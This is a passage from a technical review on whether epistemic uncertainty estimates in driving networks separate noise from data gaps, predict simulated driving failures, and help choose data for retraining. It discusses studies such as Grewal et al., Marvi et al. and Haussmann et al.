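| Ensemble | Aleatoric estimate against loss of accuracy from less data | Epistemic estimate against loss of accuracy from wrong labels | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.332 |
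| CIFAR-10, starting from pretrained weights | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | 0.545 |

The best evidence that an epistemic estimate can be insensitive to noise comes from ImageNet, where the estimate barely changed when labels were wrong but still responded to the amount of data. An aleatoric estimate should likewise not depend on the amount of data, but in the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch it rose as the training set grew, perhaps because networks trained on few images memorise them and become too confident.

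The three networks in de Jong and colleagues' pretrained ensemble all started from the same ImageNet weights and were then trained further on CIFAR-10. Their epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate changed with both kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of the high correlations they found. A car company that fine-tunes five copies of one pretrained network to save computing time should expect less disagreement among them than among five networks trained separately.

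These experiments measure averages over whole datasets and can't show whether the split is right for a single image. De Jong and colleagues also deliberately added noise by swapping labels, which leaves the images unchanged, because other kinds of noise can make the inputs unfamiliar as well. Rain, for example, hides parts of the scene and also makes the image look different from those in a mostly dry training set. So even the excellent ImageNet result doesn't show that an epistemic estimate would stay low in rain.

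### Street scenes

In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately in street scenes. They trained networks to label every pixel of an image, using frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and tested them on more game frames and on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. The change from game frames to photographs supplied the epistemic uncertainty. To create aleatoric uncertainty, they relabelled objects in five classes, including people, cars and road, as a second version of the same class with a probability of one third.

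The epistemic estimates distinguished photographs from game frames better than the aleatoric or total estimates did, and they did not follow the relabelling. The aleatoric estimates mostly did not respond to the photographs, but how well they followed the relabelling varied greatly between models. Most models put too much of their uncertainty at the borders of objects, even though the ambiguity covered whole people and cars. A model designed to produce several complete labellings of the same image did better.

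The same methods separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well on CT scans of lung nodules, where the ambiguity came from real disagreement among the four people who outlined each nodule. The epistemic estimates often followed that disagreement too. The street-scene result is encouraging, but it used artificial noise and a very visible change of scene, and a developer moving cars from Munich to Lyon would have neither. *VALUES* also did not test rain.

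### What trains an evidential network's evidence

Another problem with evidential networks is that labels alone do not determine how much evidence the network should report. Suppose that 90% of a certain kind of lidar point belong to vehicles, and the network has learned this proportion. Many pairs of α values give the right probability and differ only in the amount of evidence. Training can score these pairs by averaging the possible probabilities and then taking the logarithmic loss, or by taking the loss for each possible probability and then averaging the losses. The losses below use natural logarithms.

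| α for "vehicle" and "other" | Predicted probability | Vacuity | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.383 |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.325 | 0.330 |
| 900 and 100 | 90% | 0.002 | 0.325 | 0.326 |

The first way gives the same loss for any amount of evidence, so the network can't learn the right amount from the labels. The second always gives a lower loss for more evidence, whether the network has trained on ten such points or ten million. Developers can add a penalty for excessive evidence, but then the strength of the penalty determines the vacuity. If they apply the same penalty to every example, a dataset a thousand times larger with the same proportions leads to the same "epistemic" uncertainty.

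Theoretical work on this problem includes a 2023 paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman on how to score such distributions (cited by Mucsányi and colleagues) and a 2024 paper by Shen and others on whether the uncertainty capabilities of evidential networks are a mirage (cited by de Jong and colleagues).

The networks' success at predicting right answers shows that an evidential score can still be useful for some purposes. Turacan and colleagues give the evidence a separate training target, which avoids the problem in the table but still mixes in ambiguity.

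### Newer attempts

Manchingal's random-set networks assign belief to sets of classes, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each class. A wide range between the limits indicates high epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of the predictions correlated strongly with the network's confidence, while a measure based on the width of the range had almost no correlation with it. The measure therefore adds information that confidence doesn't contain, but this doesn't establish whether that information concerns gaps in the training data. Manchingal reports better detection of unfamiliar images than with conventional methods, but has not run de Jong and colleagues' two experiments.

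*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits the epistemic estimate by class. In driving, this could show whether the networks disagree about "pedestrian" or only about "fence" and "wall", which matters a good deal for planning. The method starts from an approximation to mutual information, so it doesn't remove the ceiling.

De Jong and colleagues reduced their error score by adjusting the dropout rate. A developer could do the same with driving data, but would have to retrain the network many times. The researchers still warn that separate estimates of the two kinds are not ready for high-stakes use without thorough testing in the intended setting.

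### A gate set on epistemic uncertainty alone

Suppose a fleet records a million frames, of which 1,000 show an unfamiliar vehicle. The cars upload each frame whose epistemic score passes a threshold, and 90% of the frames with unfamiliar vehicles pass, along with 0.1% of the rest. The cars upload about 1,900 frames, of which 900 show an unfamiliar vehicle. Now suppose that 100,000 of the ordinary frames show rain, which raises the score enough for 10% of them to pass. The cars then upload about 11,800 frames, of which the same 900 show an unfamiliar vehicle. If annotators can label only 1,000 frames chosen at random from the uploads, they will find about 76 unfamiliar vehicles instead of 474.

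Some of the rainy frames may still be useful. If the training set contained little rain, part of the rise in the score reflects epistemic uncertainty. The developer can check by labelling some rainy frames from familiar roads, retraining the ensemble with them included, and measuring the score on other rainy frames. If the score hardly falls, the gate is probably responding to noise.

A score that fails to rise on a new road is more dangerous, because the cars do not upload those frames and nobody sees them. Fog can keep the score low because of the ceiling on mutual information, and fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network can keep it low even in clear weather. A rule that also rejects frames with high aleatoric uncertainty would make the problem worse. The unfamiliar scooter in fog had an aleatoric estimate of 0.88 bits and an epistemic estimate of 0.12 bits, so the rule would discard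 the frame as too noisy to learn from.

Before relying on such a gate, a developer should test it on both familiar and new roads, each in dry weather and in rain. The score should be higher on new roads than on familiar ones in both kinds of weather, and rain alone should not raise it much. Testing only new roads in dry weather would miss both failures.

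## Whether high epistemic uncertainty predicts driving failures

Step 4 of the argument assumes that networks fail where their epistemic uncertainty is high. If the car failed where the epistemic score was low, the score would be of little use, even if rain did not affect it. Three studies have tested something close to this assumption by letting networks drive in simulators and measuring their uncertainty. In all three, high uncertainty was associated with failure, but none establishes that the association was due to epistemic uncertainty.

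### Measuring a warning

A runtime monitor is software that watches a driving system in operation and warns of trouble. *EvoEye* (2026) defines it as a function that takes the information available at one moment and returns a collision-risk score between 0 and 1. A good score separates moments that fall within a chosen time before a collision, called the prediction horizon, from all other moments.

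The monitor warns whenever the score exceeds a threshold that the developer sets. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of failures that the monitor warns of in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a failure in which it warns. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a failure, and the warning time is the interval between the warning and the failure.

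Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose a test has 10,000 one-second periods, 100 of which come just before a failure. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate gives 90 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so its precision is 48%. If only one period in 10,000 comes before a failure, the same monitor gives about 100 false alarms for each failure, and its precision drops below 1%.

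Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-failure. The AUROC is 0.5 if the scores are random and 1 if every failure scores higher than every non-failure.

### Lane keeping in snow and fog

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested dropout and ensembles as monitors for DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns front-camera images directly into driving commands. The network had to keep a car on the closed tracks of the Udacity simulator at 30 miles per hour. Its training set had more than 32,000 images, all from sunny drives.

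The test drives contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. On 51 laps the simulator added rain, snow, fog or darkness, none of which the training images showed. Grewal and colleagues call 21 of these laps extreme and 30 moderate. The other test drives took place in sunny weather, but the driving network had a deliberate fault, such as inadequate training.

The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angle across the dropout passes or the ensemble's members. Grewal and colleagues set the threshold without using any failures. They fitted a curve to the scores from normal sunny drives and chose the value that only 0.1% of normal periods should exceed for the ensembles, and 1% for dropout.

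They also tested two older monitors. SelfOracle trains a second network to compress and reconstruct sunny images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. The table gives averages over the three groups of test drives.

| Monitor | Detected 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Average precision |
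|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 40 metres in three seconds, and Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found this was enough to avoid a failure. The ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 13.6 milliseconds for dropout. These results are impressive for a method that needs so little computation, although the networks are tiny.

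Grewal and colleagues rank the monitors by the F₃ score, 10PR/(9P + R), where P is precision and R the detection rate. This score gives much more weight to detecting failures than to avoiding false alarms. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five detected every failure and had an F₃ score of 87%, even though its precision was only 42%.

Two features of the test make the monitors look better than they might on a road. According to the method section, false alarms were counted on normal sunny drives, but the results section refers to precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms did come from sunny drives, a monitor that warned whenever it snowed would have scored very well on the snowy laps, and a car can detect snow without an ensemble. Grewal and colleagues also chose each method's best settings using the same failures they report.

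The sunny drives with faulty networks are a harder test, because the weather provides no clue that a failure is coming. The ensemble of ten detected all of these failures one second ahead and 87% of them three seconds ahead. But the recordings came from an earlier study, and Grewal and colleagues trained the ensembles themselves, so the networks whose disagreement they measured were apparently not the ones driving. When a badly trained network let the car drift towards the edge of the track, the ensembles may have been responding to the unusual view. That response could be a useful warning, but it would not show that the driving network was uncertain.

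Even the strict threshold would produce many false alarms in ordinary traffic. If 0.1% of normal one-second periods exceed it, the monitor gives 3.6 false alarms per hour. According to Kalra and Paddock's figures, Americans reported one crash per 526,000 miles or so, which is about 17,500 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. The monitor would give about 63,000 false alarms in that time. A driver would switch it off long before then, but a developer looking for recordings to review might accept it, because 63,000 one-second clips make only 17.5 hours of video.

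### Stopping for an obstacle

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, connected a driving network's uncertainty to the car's brakes. The network steered a car in the CARLA simulator by choosing among ranges of steering angle based on small greyscale camera images. They approximated the posterior over its weights in three ways: dropout; variational inference, which fits a bell curve to the possible values of the weights; and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples of the weights without assuming any shape for the posterior.

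In one experiment, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. At each moment, the software calculated the "decision confidence", the probability that a network drawn from the posterior would steer within a set tolerance of the chosen angle. If this fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and if it fell below 0.6, the car braked and handed over control. The car also slowed down if the mutual information exceeded 0.45.

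In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the estimated safety of the network trained by variational inference from 0.00, meaning that the car hit the obstacle on essentially every run, to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and issued no takeover requests.

This is a large effect, but Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds using what they learned from watching the network approach the obstacle without warnings. The experiment shows that engineers can use uncertainty to prevent a failure they already know about. Validation is mostly concerned with failures that nobody knows about yet, and the same thresholds might not catch those.

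The paper's statistical guarantee concerns how accurately the simulated runs estimate the probability of staying safe. If the tester runs the scenario n times, where

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²),

the estimate will be within θ of the true probability, except with a chance of at most γ. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this requires 738 runs. The result holds for that scenario and network, over a fixed period, in that simulator. It does not cover scenarios that the tester never simulated, or differences between CARLA and a real road.

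The same bound applies to decision confidence if the developer samples networks instead of simulating runs. With 738 networks, a developer could estimate within 0.05 how likely a network is to agree with the chosen steering. If nearly all of them would steer into the obstacle, the estimate would correctly be close to 1, because the bound applies to how often the networks agree and not to whether they are right.

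Michelmore and colleagues also tested the three methods at a roundabout, with training data from clear weather only. Only dropout achieved a perfect safety score in the training conditions. In other weather, its score was 0.87 excluding rain and 0.58 including it. Across all weather conditions, variational inference scored 0.91 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.77. These scores describe only the steering. The paper doesn't report whether the dropout network's uncertainty rose in the rain where it failed, which would have directly tested whether high epistemic uncertainty predicts driving failures.

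### 113,000 simulated drives

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg, ran the largest of the three tests in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained one network to drive up to 32 simulated road users at once. During training, half of the road users received a reward for raising the epistemic uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, and the other half learned to handle this behaviour. The network received the positions and speeds of other road users and the shape of the road, not camera images.

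Marvi and colleagues had all the road users drive normally on 10,000 unseen maps from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They sorted about 113,000 individual drives by uncertainty into ten equal groups. A drive counted as a failure if it ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

The score is clearly useful for deciding which drives to review first, since it separates them by a factor of nearly 15 in failure rate. But the least uncertain tenth still contained about 114 failures, and because the failure rate rose steadily with uncertainty, every other group had a rate of at least 1.01%. A developer who reviewed only the most uncertain tenth would therefore miss at least 38% of all the failures.

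Marvi and colleagues also converted the scores into failure probabilities, using a curve fitted on 1,000 training maps. On the unseen maps, the predicted and observed probabilities differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. They call this well calibrated, and it is accurate enough to identify drives with a 15% risk of failure. But the estimates are too coarse to establish how safe the safest group is, because that group's failure rate is smaller than the average error. They report no warning times, so the test doesn't show how early a car could have reacted.

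The score may not isolate epistemic uncertainty. It is the sum of two quantities computed from five dropout passes. The first is the mutual information between the choice of action and the sampled network, which is the usual epistemic estimate, and the second is the standard deviation of the predicted future reward. At a crowded crossing, a tiny difference in timing can determine whether the vehicle reaches its goal or collides, so small changes to the network could greatly alter the predicted reward no matter how many crossings it has trained on. Marvi and colleagues describe the score as a "difficulty detector", which is a safer claim. They did not test whether it falls with more training on the same situations, or whether it predicts failure better than a count of nearby vehicles.

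Training against the uncertainty-raising neighbours seemed to help. The share of road users that reached their goals without colliding rose from 99.29% to 99.41% on the Waymo maps, and from 97.97% to 99.12% on maps from another dataset, nuPlan. But the collision rate on the Waymo maps also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%. The two rates presumably count different things, because if 99.41% of road users reached their goals without colliding, at most 0.59% can have collided.

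### Epistemic or total uncertainty

None of these three studies compares an epistemic score with the total uncertainty of the same networks. The networks in Grewal and colleagues' experiment output driving commands without an estimate of noise, so there was no aleatoric part to compare. The results are therefore stronger evidence that uncertainty in general predicts failure than that epistemic uncertainty in particular does. In an early experiment by Kendall and Gal, discarding the most uncertain pixels improved accuracy about equally whether epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was used to rank them.

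There is evidence that epistemic estimates may not be needed to recognise object detectors' failures. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, looked for false detections in three driving datasets. Their method used only the aleatoric uncertainty of each box's position and the entropy of its class probabilities, and it recognised 36% to 60% more failures than conventional approaches. Neither quantity requires an ensemble or dropout. Adding an epistemic estimate might still improve the results.

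The closest test in favour of epistemic uncertainty used robot arms. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a vision-language-action model, a network that receives images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Recent driving systems use the same design. Lee and Har estimated epistemic uncertainty by making small random changes to the model's weights and measuring how much the planned movements varied. For comparison, they sampled several movements from the unchanged model, which measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for three sets of tasks in which they had moved the objects.

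| Set of tasks | Robot succeeded | Changing the weights | Sampling movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 |
| Different objects | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 |
| Different goals | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 |

The epistemic score did better in all three, though the margin was small except where both did badly. Sampling gave earlier warnings on the spatial and goal tasks, and warning time matters more in a car than on a table-top. Lee and Har also report the best average over all their simulated tests. A robot gripper's failures are only a rough guide to driving failures, but driving researchers should repeat this comparison.

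Comparing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty may matter less for judging whether a car is safe enough to release. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that separating the two is "not crucial", because engineers can combine both into a single estimate of risk. It still recommends distinguishing them to help engineers understand and address uncertainty.

### Newer monitors and real recordings

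Recent work on real recordings and on vision-language-action models has mostly tested signals other than epistemic uncertainty. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests Alpamayo R1, a driving model with ten billion weights that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. The researchers corrupted the sensor data from 1,996 real driving sequences in eight ways. According to *When and How Severely* (2026), when a corruption changed the explanation, the error in the path was 5.3 times as large as when it did not. This is a strong association, but detecting the change requires the uncorrupted recording, which a car in real fog does not have.

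Other methods do not need a clean recording. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the planned path is consistent with the model's own explanation of its intended action. *AlpaSafe* (2026) uses the model's internal state to predict the risk of a collision or of leaving the road, then uses that prediction to choose among eight candidate paths. In 525 scenes, this lowered the rate of such events compared with taking the first path or a random one, but the paper calls the results exploratory, partly because the researchers chose the selection rule using scenes they had already evaluated.

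*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared complicated monitors with simple ones. For VAD, an end-to-end planner, a failure meant a large average distance between the planned path and the reference path. A complicated monitor trained on the planner's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.868, while a simple one that received only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that maps lanes, the complicated monitor reached 0.780 and the simple one 0.825.

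The comparison with uncertainty methods is indirect, because Advani's monitors learn from labelled failures and an ensemble doesn't need any. But it sets a standard that the three simulator studies don't test uncertainty against. A car turning sharply at speed is more likely to deviate from a reference path than one driving straight ahead, and a monitor can detect that risk without estimating what the network has learned. Before a company uses an ensemble, it should check that disagreement among the ensemble's networks predicts failures that speed, steering and the planned path do not.

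### What a simulator can show

In a simulator, researchers can cause thousands of driving failures without hurting anybody and count how many occur when the model's uncertainty is low. They can also repeat a drive with only the weather changed to test whether the weather caused a failure.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) tests Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator, but Nvidia trained them on real recordings, so every scene is unfamiliar to them. The paper therefore treats the size of its effects as an upper bound. The same problem would distort an epistemic score, which might be high on every simulated street and so do little to show which real streets are a problem. Training a network in the simulator avoids this, but then the test covers only simulated streets.

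Simulation rules also affect what counts as a failure. In Marvi and colleagues' nuPlan test, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the tested car, which raised the collision rate for every method. In their test on a third dataset, Argoverse 2, the software counted about 27% of drives as leaving the road. The dataset has no marked road edges, and the substitute boundary cut across junctions, so legal turns were counted as leaving the road.

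Tests on real recordings have a different limitation, which is that they can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the network's plan, because other road users reacted to what the car actually did. A plan to pass a parked lorry slightly earlier than the human driver did may have a large path error and still be safe, while a path only half a metre from the recorded one may hit a cyclist. So neither kind of test supports a claim that uncertainty would predict a given share of crashes on public roads.

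### Networks that share a blind spot

The failures in Marvi and colleagues' least uncertain tenth are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs with low estimated uncertainty. Such errors can arise in at least three ways. The first is that all the networks make the same mistake. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, illustrate this with two detectors and an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Any method of combining their outputs must therefore get between one third of the objects (the person) and two thirds (the person and the bicycle) right. No voting rule can recover the dog, and measuring disagreement cannot reveal the error, because the detectors agree that nothing is there.

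Networks trained on the same images and labels are especially likely to share such errors. In moderate weather, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of five networks detected 70% of failures three seconds in advance, and their ensemble of 50 networks of the same kind detected the same share. In the remaining cases, the outputs of the 50 networks did not differ enough to pass the threshold. Both ensembles detected every failure one second in advance, so there may have been nothing unusual to detect three seconds before.

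In Lee and Har's tasks with different objects, the robot failed on 79% of attempts, yet the changed copies of the network disagreed only slightly more on failures than on successes. This suggests a weakness in the uncertainty estimate that is harder to fix. Lee and Har cite earlier findings that such models sometimes repeat memorised movements with confidence after the scene has changed. If a model reaches for where a cup used to be, copies with slightly different weights may all reach for the same place.

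### Objects without a box

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box and therefore no uncertainty for that pedestrian, so the average uncertainty of the frame may be normal. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reported that the best detectors of the time missed far more objects than they falsely detected. It added that false detections are easier to discover, because the test driver notices when the car brakes or swerves for something that isn't there. A missed object may go unnoticed unless the car hits it.

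Removing uncertain boxes makes this worse. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that a filter can only lower the share of objects found, since it never adds boxes. Suppose a detector finds 900 objects, misses 100 and outputs 100 false boxes. If the filter removes 5% of the correct boxes, the car loses 45 real objects, and by their formula the filter must also remove at least 55% of the false boxes to keep the F1 score from falling.

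Finding missed objects takes a separate method. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) trained a second network on the internal features of a traffic-sign detector to raise an alarm when the detector missed a sign. At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of the alarms were correct on both a Belgian and a German dataset. So the features contained evidence of signs for which the detector had output no box. But the second network was trained only on traffic signs.

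A second detector can also help if it makes different mistakes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds an independent detector to existing driving networks, along with a rule-based check of each planned path and a way to plan alternatives. In simulated drives with rare hazards, collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared, which the paper attributes mainly to the corrected detections. The system checks for physical conflicts between the path and the detected objects, so it doesn't depend on the driving network being uncertain.

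### Objects outside the list of classes

A classifier divides its probability among the classes on its list, which often has no "none of these" option. Suppose the list is "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", and a loose horse produces scores of 0, 0 and 5. Softmax converts these into a 98.7% probability of "vehicle" and an entropy of about 0.11 bits. If the other members of an ensemble give similar scores, the epistemic estimate is also close to zero. The car might still avoid the horse, but it would predict that the horse will move like a vehicle.

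How often this happens on real roads is hard to measure from ordinary driving datasets, because annotators usually label only the listed classes. Kendall and Gal's photographs of rooms are a rough substitute, since their road-scene network had no classes for sofas or lamps. The network's epistemic score was nearly nine times as high on these photographs as on roads, which is encouraging for whole scenes of unfamiliar objects. A horse on an otherwise normal road is a harder case, because it takes up so little of the image that the average score over all pixels would barely change even if the network were highly uncertain about the horse.

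## Choosing data for retraining

The case for using epistemic uncertainty is strongest in active learning, where a developer chooses which unlabelled examples to label and train on. Confident errors do less harm here than in judging whether a car is safe, because an epistemic score that misses half of the recordings worth labelling can still get the developer a better network for the same money. A clear test is whether the chosen examples produce a better network than the same number picked at random.

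### One cycle in a fleet

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system that the chipmaker NVIDIA built for this purpose. They used it to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night, which their existing training set of 850,000 images hardly covered. The cycle had six steps:

1. Record. Cars collected images on the road, and engineers used the recording details to shortlist 2 million taken at night.
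2. Score. An ensemble of eight detectors processed every image, and the software reduced the result to one number per image.
3. Select. The software took the 19,000 highest-scoring images, alternating between the scores for people and for bicycles.
4. Label. Annotators drew a box around each object.
5. Retrain. Engineers trained a new detector on the old and new images together.
6. Test again. They tested the new detector on night images held back from training, and also on the old test set.

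The next cycle would begin with the new detector, whose scores will differ.

The detector gives a probability for each patch of the image, so each patch has its own uncertainty, and step 2 has to combine these into one score. Averaging over patches would hide a small object, such as a loose horse on an otherwise ordinary road. Taking the highest value would reveal the object if the networks disagreed about its patch, but a single odd patch could then decide the score. In Haussmann and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, taking the highest value worked slightly better for mutual information.

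Experts chose another 19,000 night images by hand. On a test set drawn from both selections, retraining on the software's images improved bicycle detection by 5.9% over the old detector, while retraining on the experts' images improved it by 1.4%. But half of that test set resembled the images the software had picked. On test images from the experts' selection alone, bicycle detection improved by 3.2% with the software's images and 2.3% with the experts', and the gains in detecting people were nearly equal. This is still a good result for the software, especially since labelling the two sets cost about the same. However, nobody trained a detector on 19,000 random night images, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from adding night images.

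### A thousand pictures of fog

Suppose a camera records a thousand images of fog so thick that a shape at the kerb is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a post. A rule that ranks images by total entropy puts all thousand at the top. Annotators can't see through the fog any better than the network can. Even if another sensor supplied the correct labels, they would teach the network only that such shapes are pedestrians about half the time. A hundred labels would establish that share to within about 10 percentage points, and a thousand to within about 3.

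Some evidence suggests that ambiguous images are less useful for training, even with correct labels. In *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied images from roadside cameras, which often show distant or hidden vehicles whose position is unclear from a single view. After people sorted the images into "learnable" and "ambiguous" groups, Mao and colleagues trained one detector on each group, with the same budget and mix of classes. They used the dataset's original labels, which annotators typically produce by cross-checking other views or sensors. The detector trained on ambiguous images was worse at finding cars and pedestrians and about the same for cyclists.

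In principle, selecting images by mutual information avoids the foggy ones, because they score zero when the networks agree. The canopied scooter, on which the networks were evenly split, scores 0.92 bits and goes to the annotators first. In practice, this method works only as well as the estimate separates noise from gaps in training, and the experiments on disentanglement gave mixed results.

Selecting frames by mutual information can still produce near-duplicates. A car that waits behind the scooter for ten seconds records 300 frames at 30 frames per second, and each scores about 0.92 bits, for a total of 276 bits. But in this example the labels can reveal only which half of the networks is right, which is 1 bit of information. The first label provides about 0.92 bits, leaving 0.08 for the other 299 labels combined. Because the software computes every score before any frame is labelled,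 a developer who takes the highest-scoring frames one by one may label 300 frames of the same scooter.

Labelling one frame at a time, then retraining and rescoring the rest, would solve this, but it is impractical for a large detector. The usual remedy is to consider how much the frames differ from one another. One rule that Haussmann and colleagues tested repeatedly picks the frame with the largest product of uncertainty and feature distance from the nearest frame already picked. Once the first frame of the scooter is picked, the second has a product close to zero because its features are almost the same.

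With a batch of 10,000 images, random selection gave an accuracy score of 69.7, choosing the images with the highest uncertainty scores gave 70.4, and the best rule that also used distance to favor diverse images gave 71.3. Adding diversity therefore raised accuracy by 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.7 points that uncertainty ranking gained over random selection. However, Haussmann and colleagues tried ten variants of the combined rule, so the best result may be partly due to luck, and two of the ten did worse than uncertainty ranking alone. Current systems also combine uncertainty and diversity. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) describes a loop that first filters images by uncertainty and then picks the most diverse of those that remain.

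### How many labels selection saves

In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018), an early driving study, researchers trained a steering network on more than seven hours of driving in a converted Toyota Prius. The "sampling" in the title refers to Monte Carlo dropout, not to choosing data. The network's model uncertainty was highest in tight turns, where the training set had the fewest examples. A developer choosing data for retraining would want an uncertainty score to behave this way, but the paper does not report selecting data or reducing the number of labels needed.

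In *Deep Active Learning for Efficient Training of a LiDAR 3D Object Detector*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2019) measured how many labels could be saved by labelling the objects a network was most uncertain about. They used 31,500 objects from the KITTI driving dataset and hid the labels. The network started with 1,000 labelled objects, 200 from each of five classes. In each of 60 rounds, it scored the remaining objects, received labels for the 200 most uncertain ones and trained again from scratch. The baseline received labels for 200 random objects per round. Feng and colleagues ran the experiment three times and counted how many labels each method needed to come close to the performance of a network trained on the whole set.

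| Selection rule | Labels to come within 2 points of full classification accuracy | Saving | Labels to bring position and size error within 75% of the full network's | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11,400 | – | 4,600 | – |
| Entropy, one network | 6,000 | 47% | 3,800 | 17% |
| Entropy, dropout | 5,600 | 51% | 3,800 | 17% |
| Entropy, ensemble of 5 | 4,400 | 61% | 3,200 | 30% |
| Mutual information, dropout | 6,000 | 47% | 2,000 | 57% |
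| Mutual information, ensemble of 5 | 6,000 | 47% | 2,200 | 52% |

All five rules clearly beat random selection. The largest saving came from an ensemble using total entropy rather than mutual information. For classification, mutual information saved no more labels than the entropy of a single ordinary network. It did much better for position and size when labels were few, but that advantage mostly disappeared as labels were added. Every rule saved only 13% to 18% of the labels when the target was to come within 5% of the full network's error.

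The experiment was also easier than real driving because Feng and colleagues took the objects' locations from the existing labels, as if a perfect camera detector had found them all. In a second experiment they used a real camera detector, which found 92% of small vehicles and 86% of people, and selection still beat the baseline. But the lidar network never received the objects that the camera detector missed, so those objects could not be selected for labeling.

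Some of the saving probably came from balancing the classes. Cars and vans made up 78% of the objects and trams only 1.3%. The ensemble with total entropy requested fewer cars and vans than random selection, and more of everything else. A developer could get part of this benefit by requesting more examples of trams.

Haussmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained six detectors on 100,000 images, used different rules to select another 200,000 from a pool of about 750,000, and retrained. Random selection scored 73.4. Mutual information from the ensemble scored 75.3 and plain entropy 75.2, a difference too small to matter. Mutual information from dropout scored 72.0, worse than random selection.

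These figures treat every image as equal work to label, although drawing boxes takes longer for a crowded junction than for an empty road. The images chosen by mutual information contained 4.8 million boxes, compared with 5.3 million for entropy and 3.7 million for random selection. So mutual information was about as accurate as entropy with 10% fewer boxes, but it used 29% more boxes than random selection. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) proposes comparing methods by the number of objects labelled, both because images differ in labelling effort and because some methods select whole images while others select single objects.

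### Epistemic uncertainty against plain entropy

The most direct recent test is evidence against using epistemic scores to choose data. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared selection rules on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, starting from a random 5% of each pool. Selecting data by the entropy of the detector's class probabilities beat the standard uncertainty-based rules in every round, and beat random selection by up to 7 points of mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors. Entropy worked almost equally well whether it came from a detector with dropout or from an ordinary one, so the developer could skip the extra computation that dropout requires.

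They also tested preferring images with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, a rule that follows from the argument for epistemic uncertainty. It brought no advantage, and it performed so poorly in the first round that they suggest not using it there. Their explanation is that the validation images also include noisy scenes, and a detector trained without such scenes is less prepared for them. A fleet that drives in rain would have the same problem if its detector were trained this way.

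This seems to contradict Mao and colleagues, whose method begins by favouring images in which the network is confident about depth. But the tasks differ: a single roadside camera gives little information about how far away a vehicle is, whereas Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' detector only had to find the vehicle's outline in the image. Ambiguous labels may be nearly useless for estimating depth but still help a detector find outlines. Favouring images with confident depth estimates can also exclude very useful ones, an effect that neither comparison measures. For example, a network may be unsure of the depth of an overturned truck because its training data contained none.

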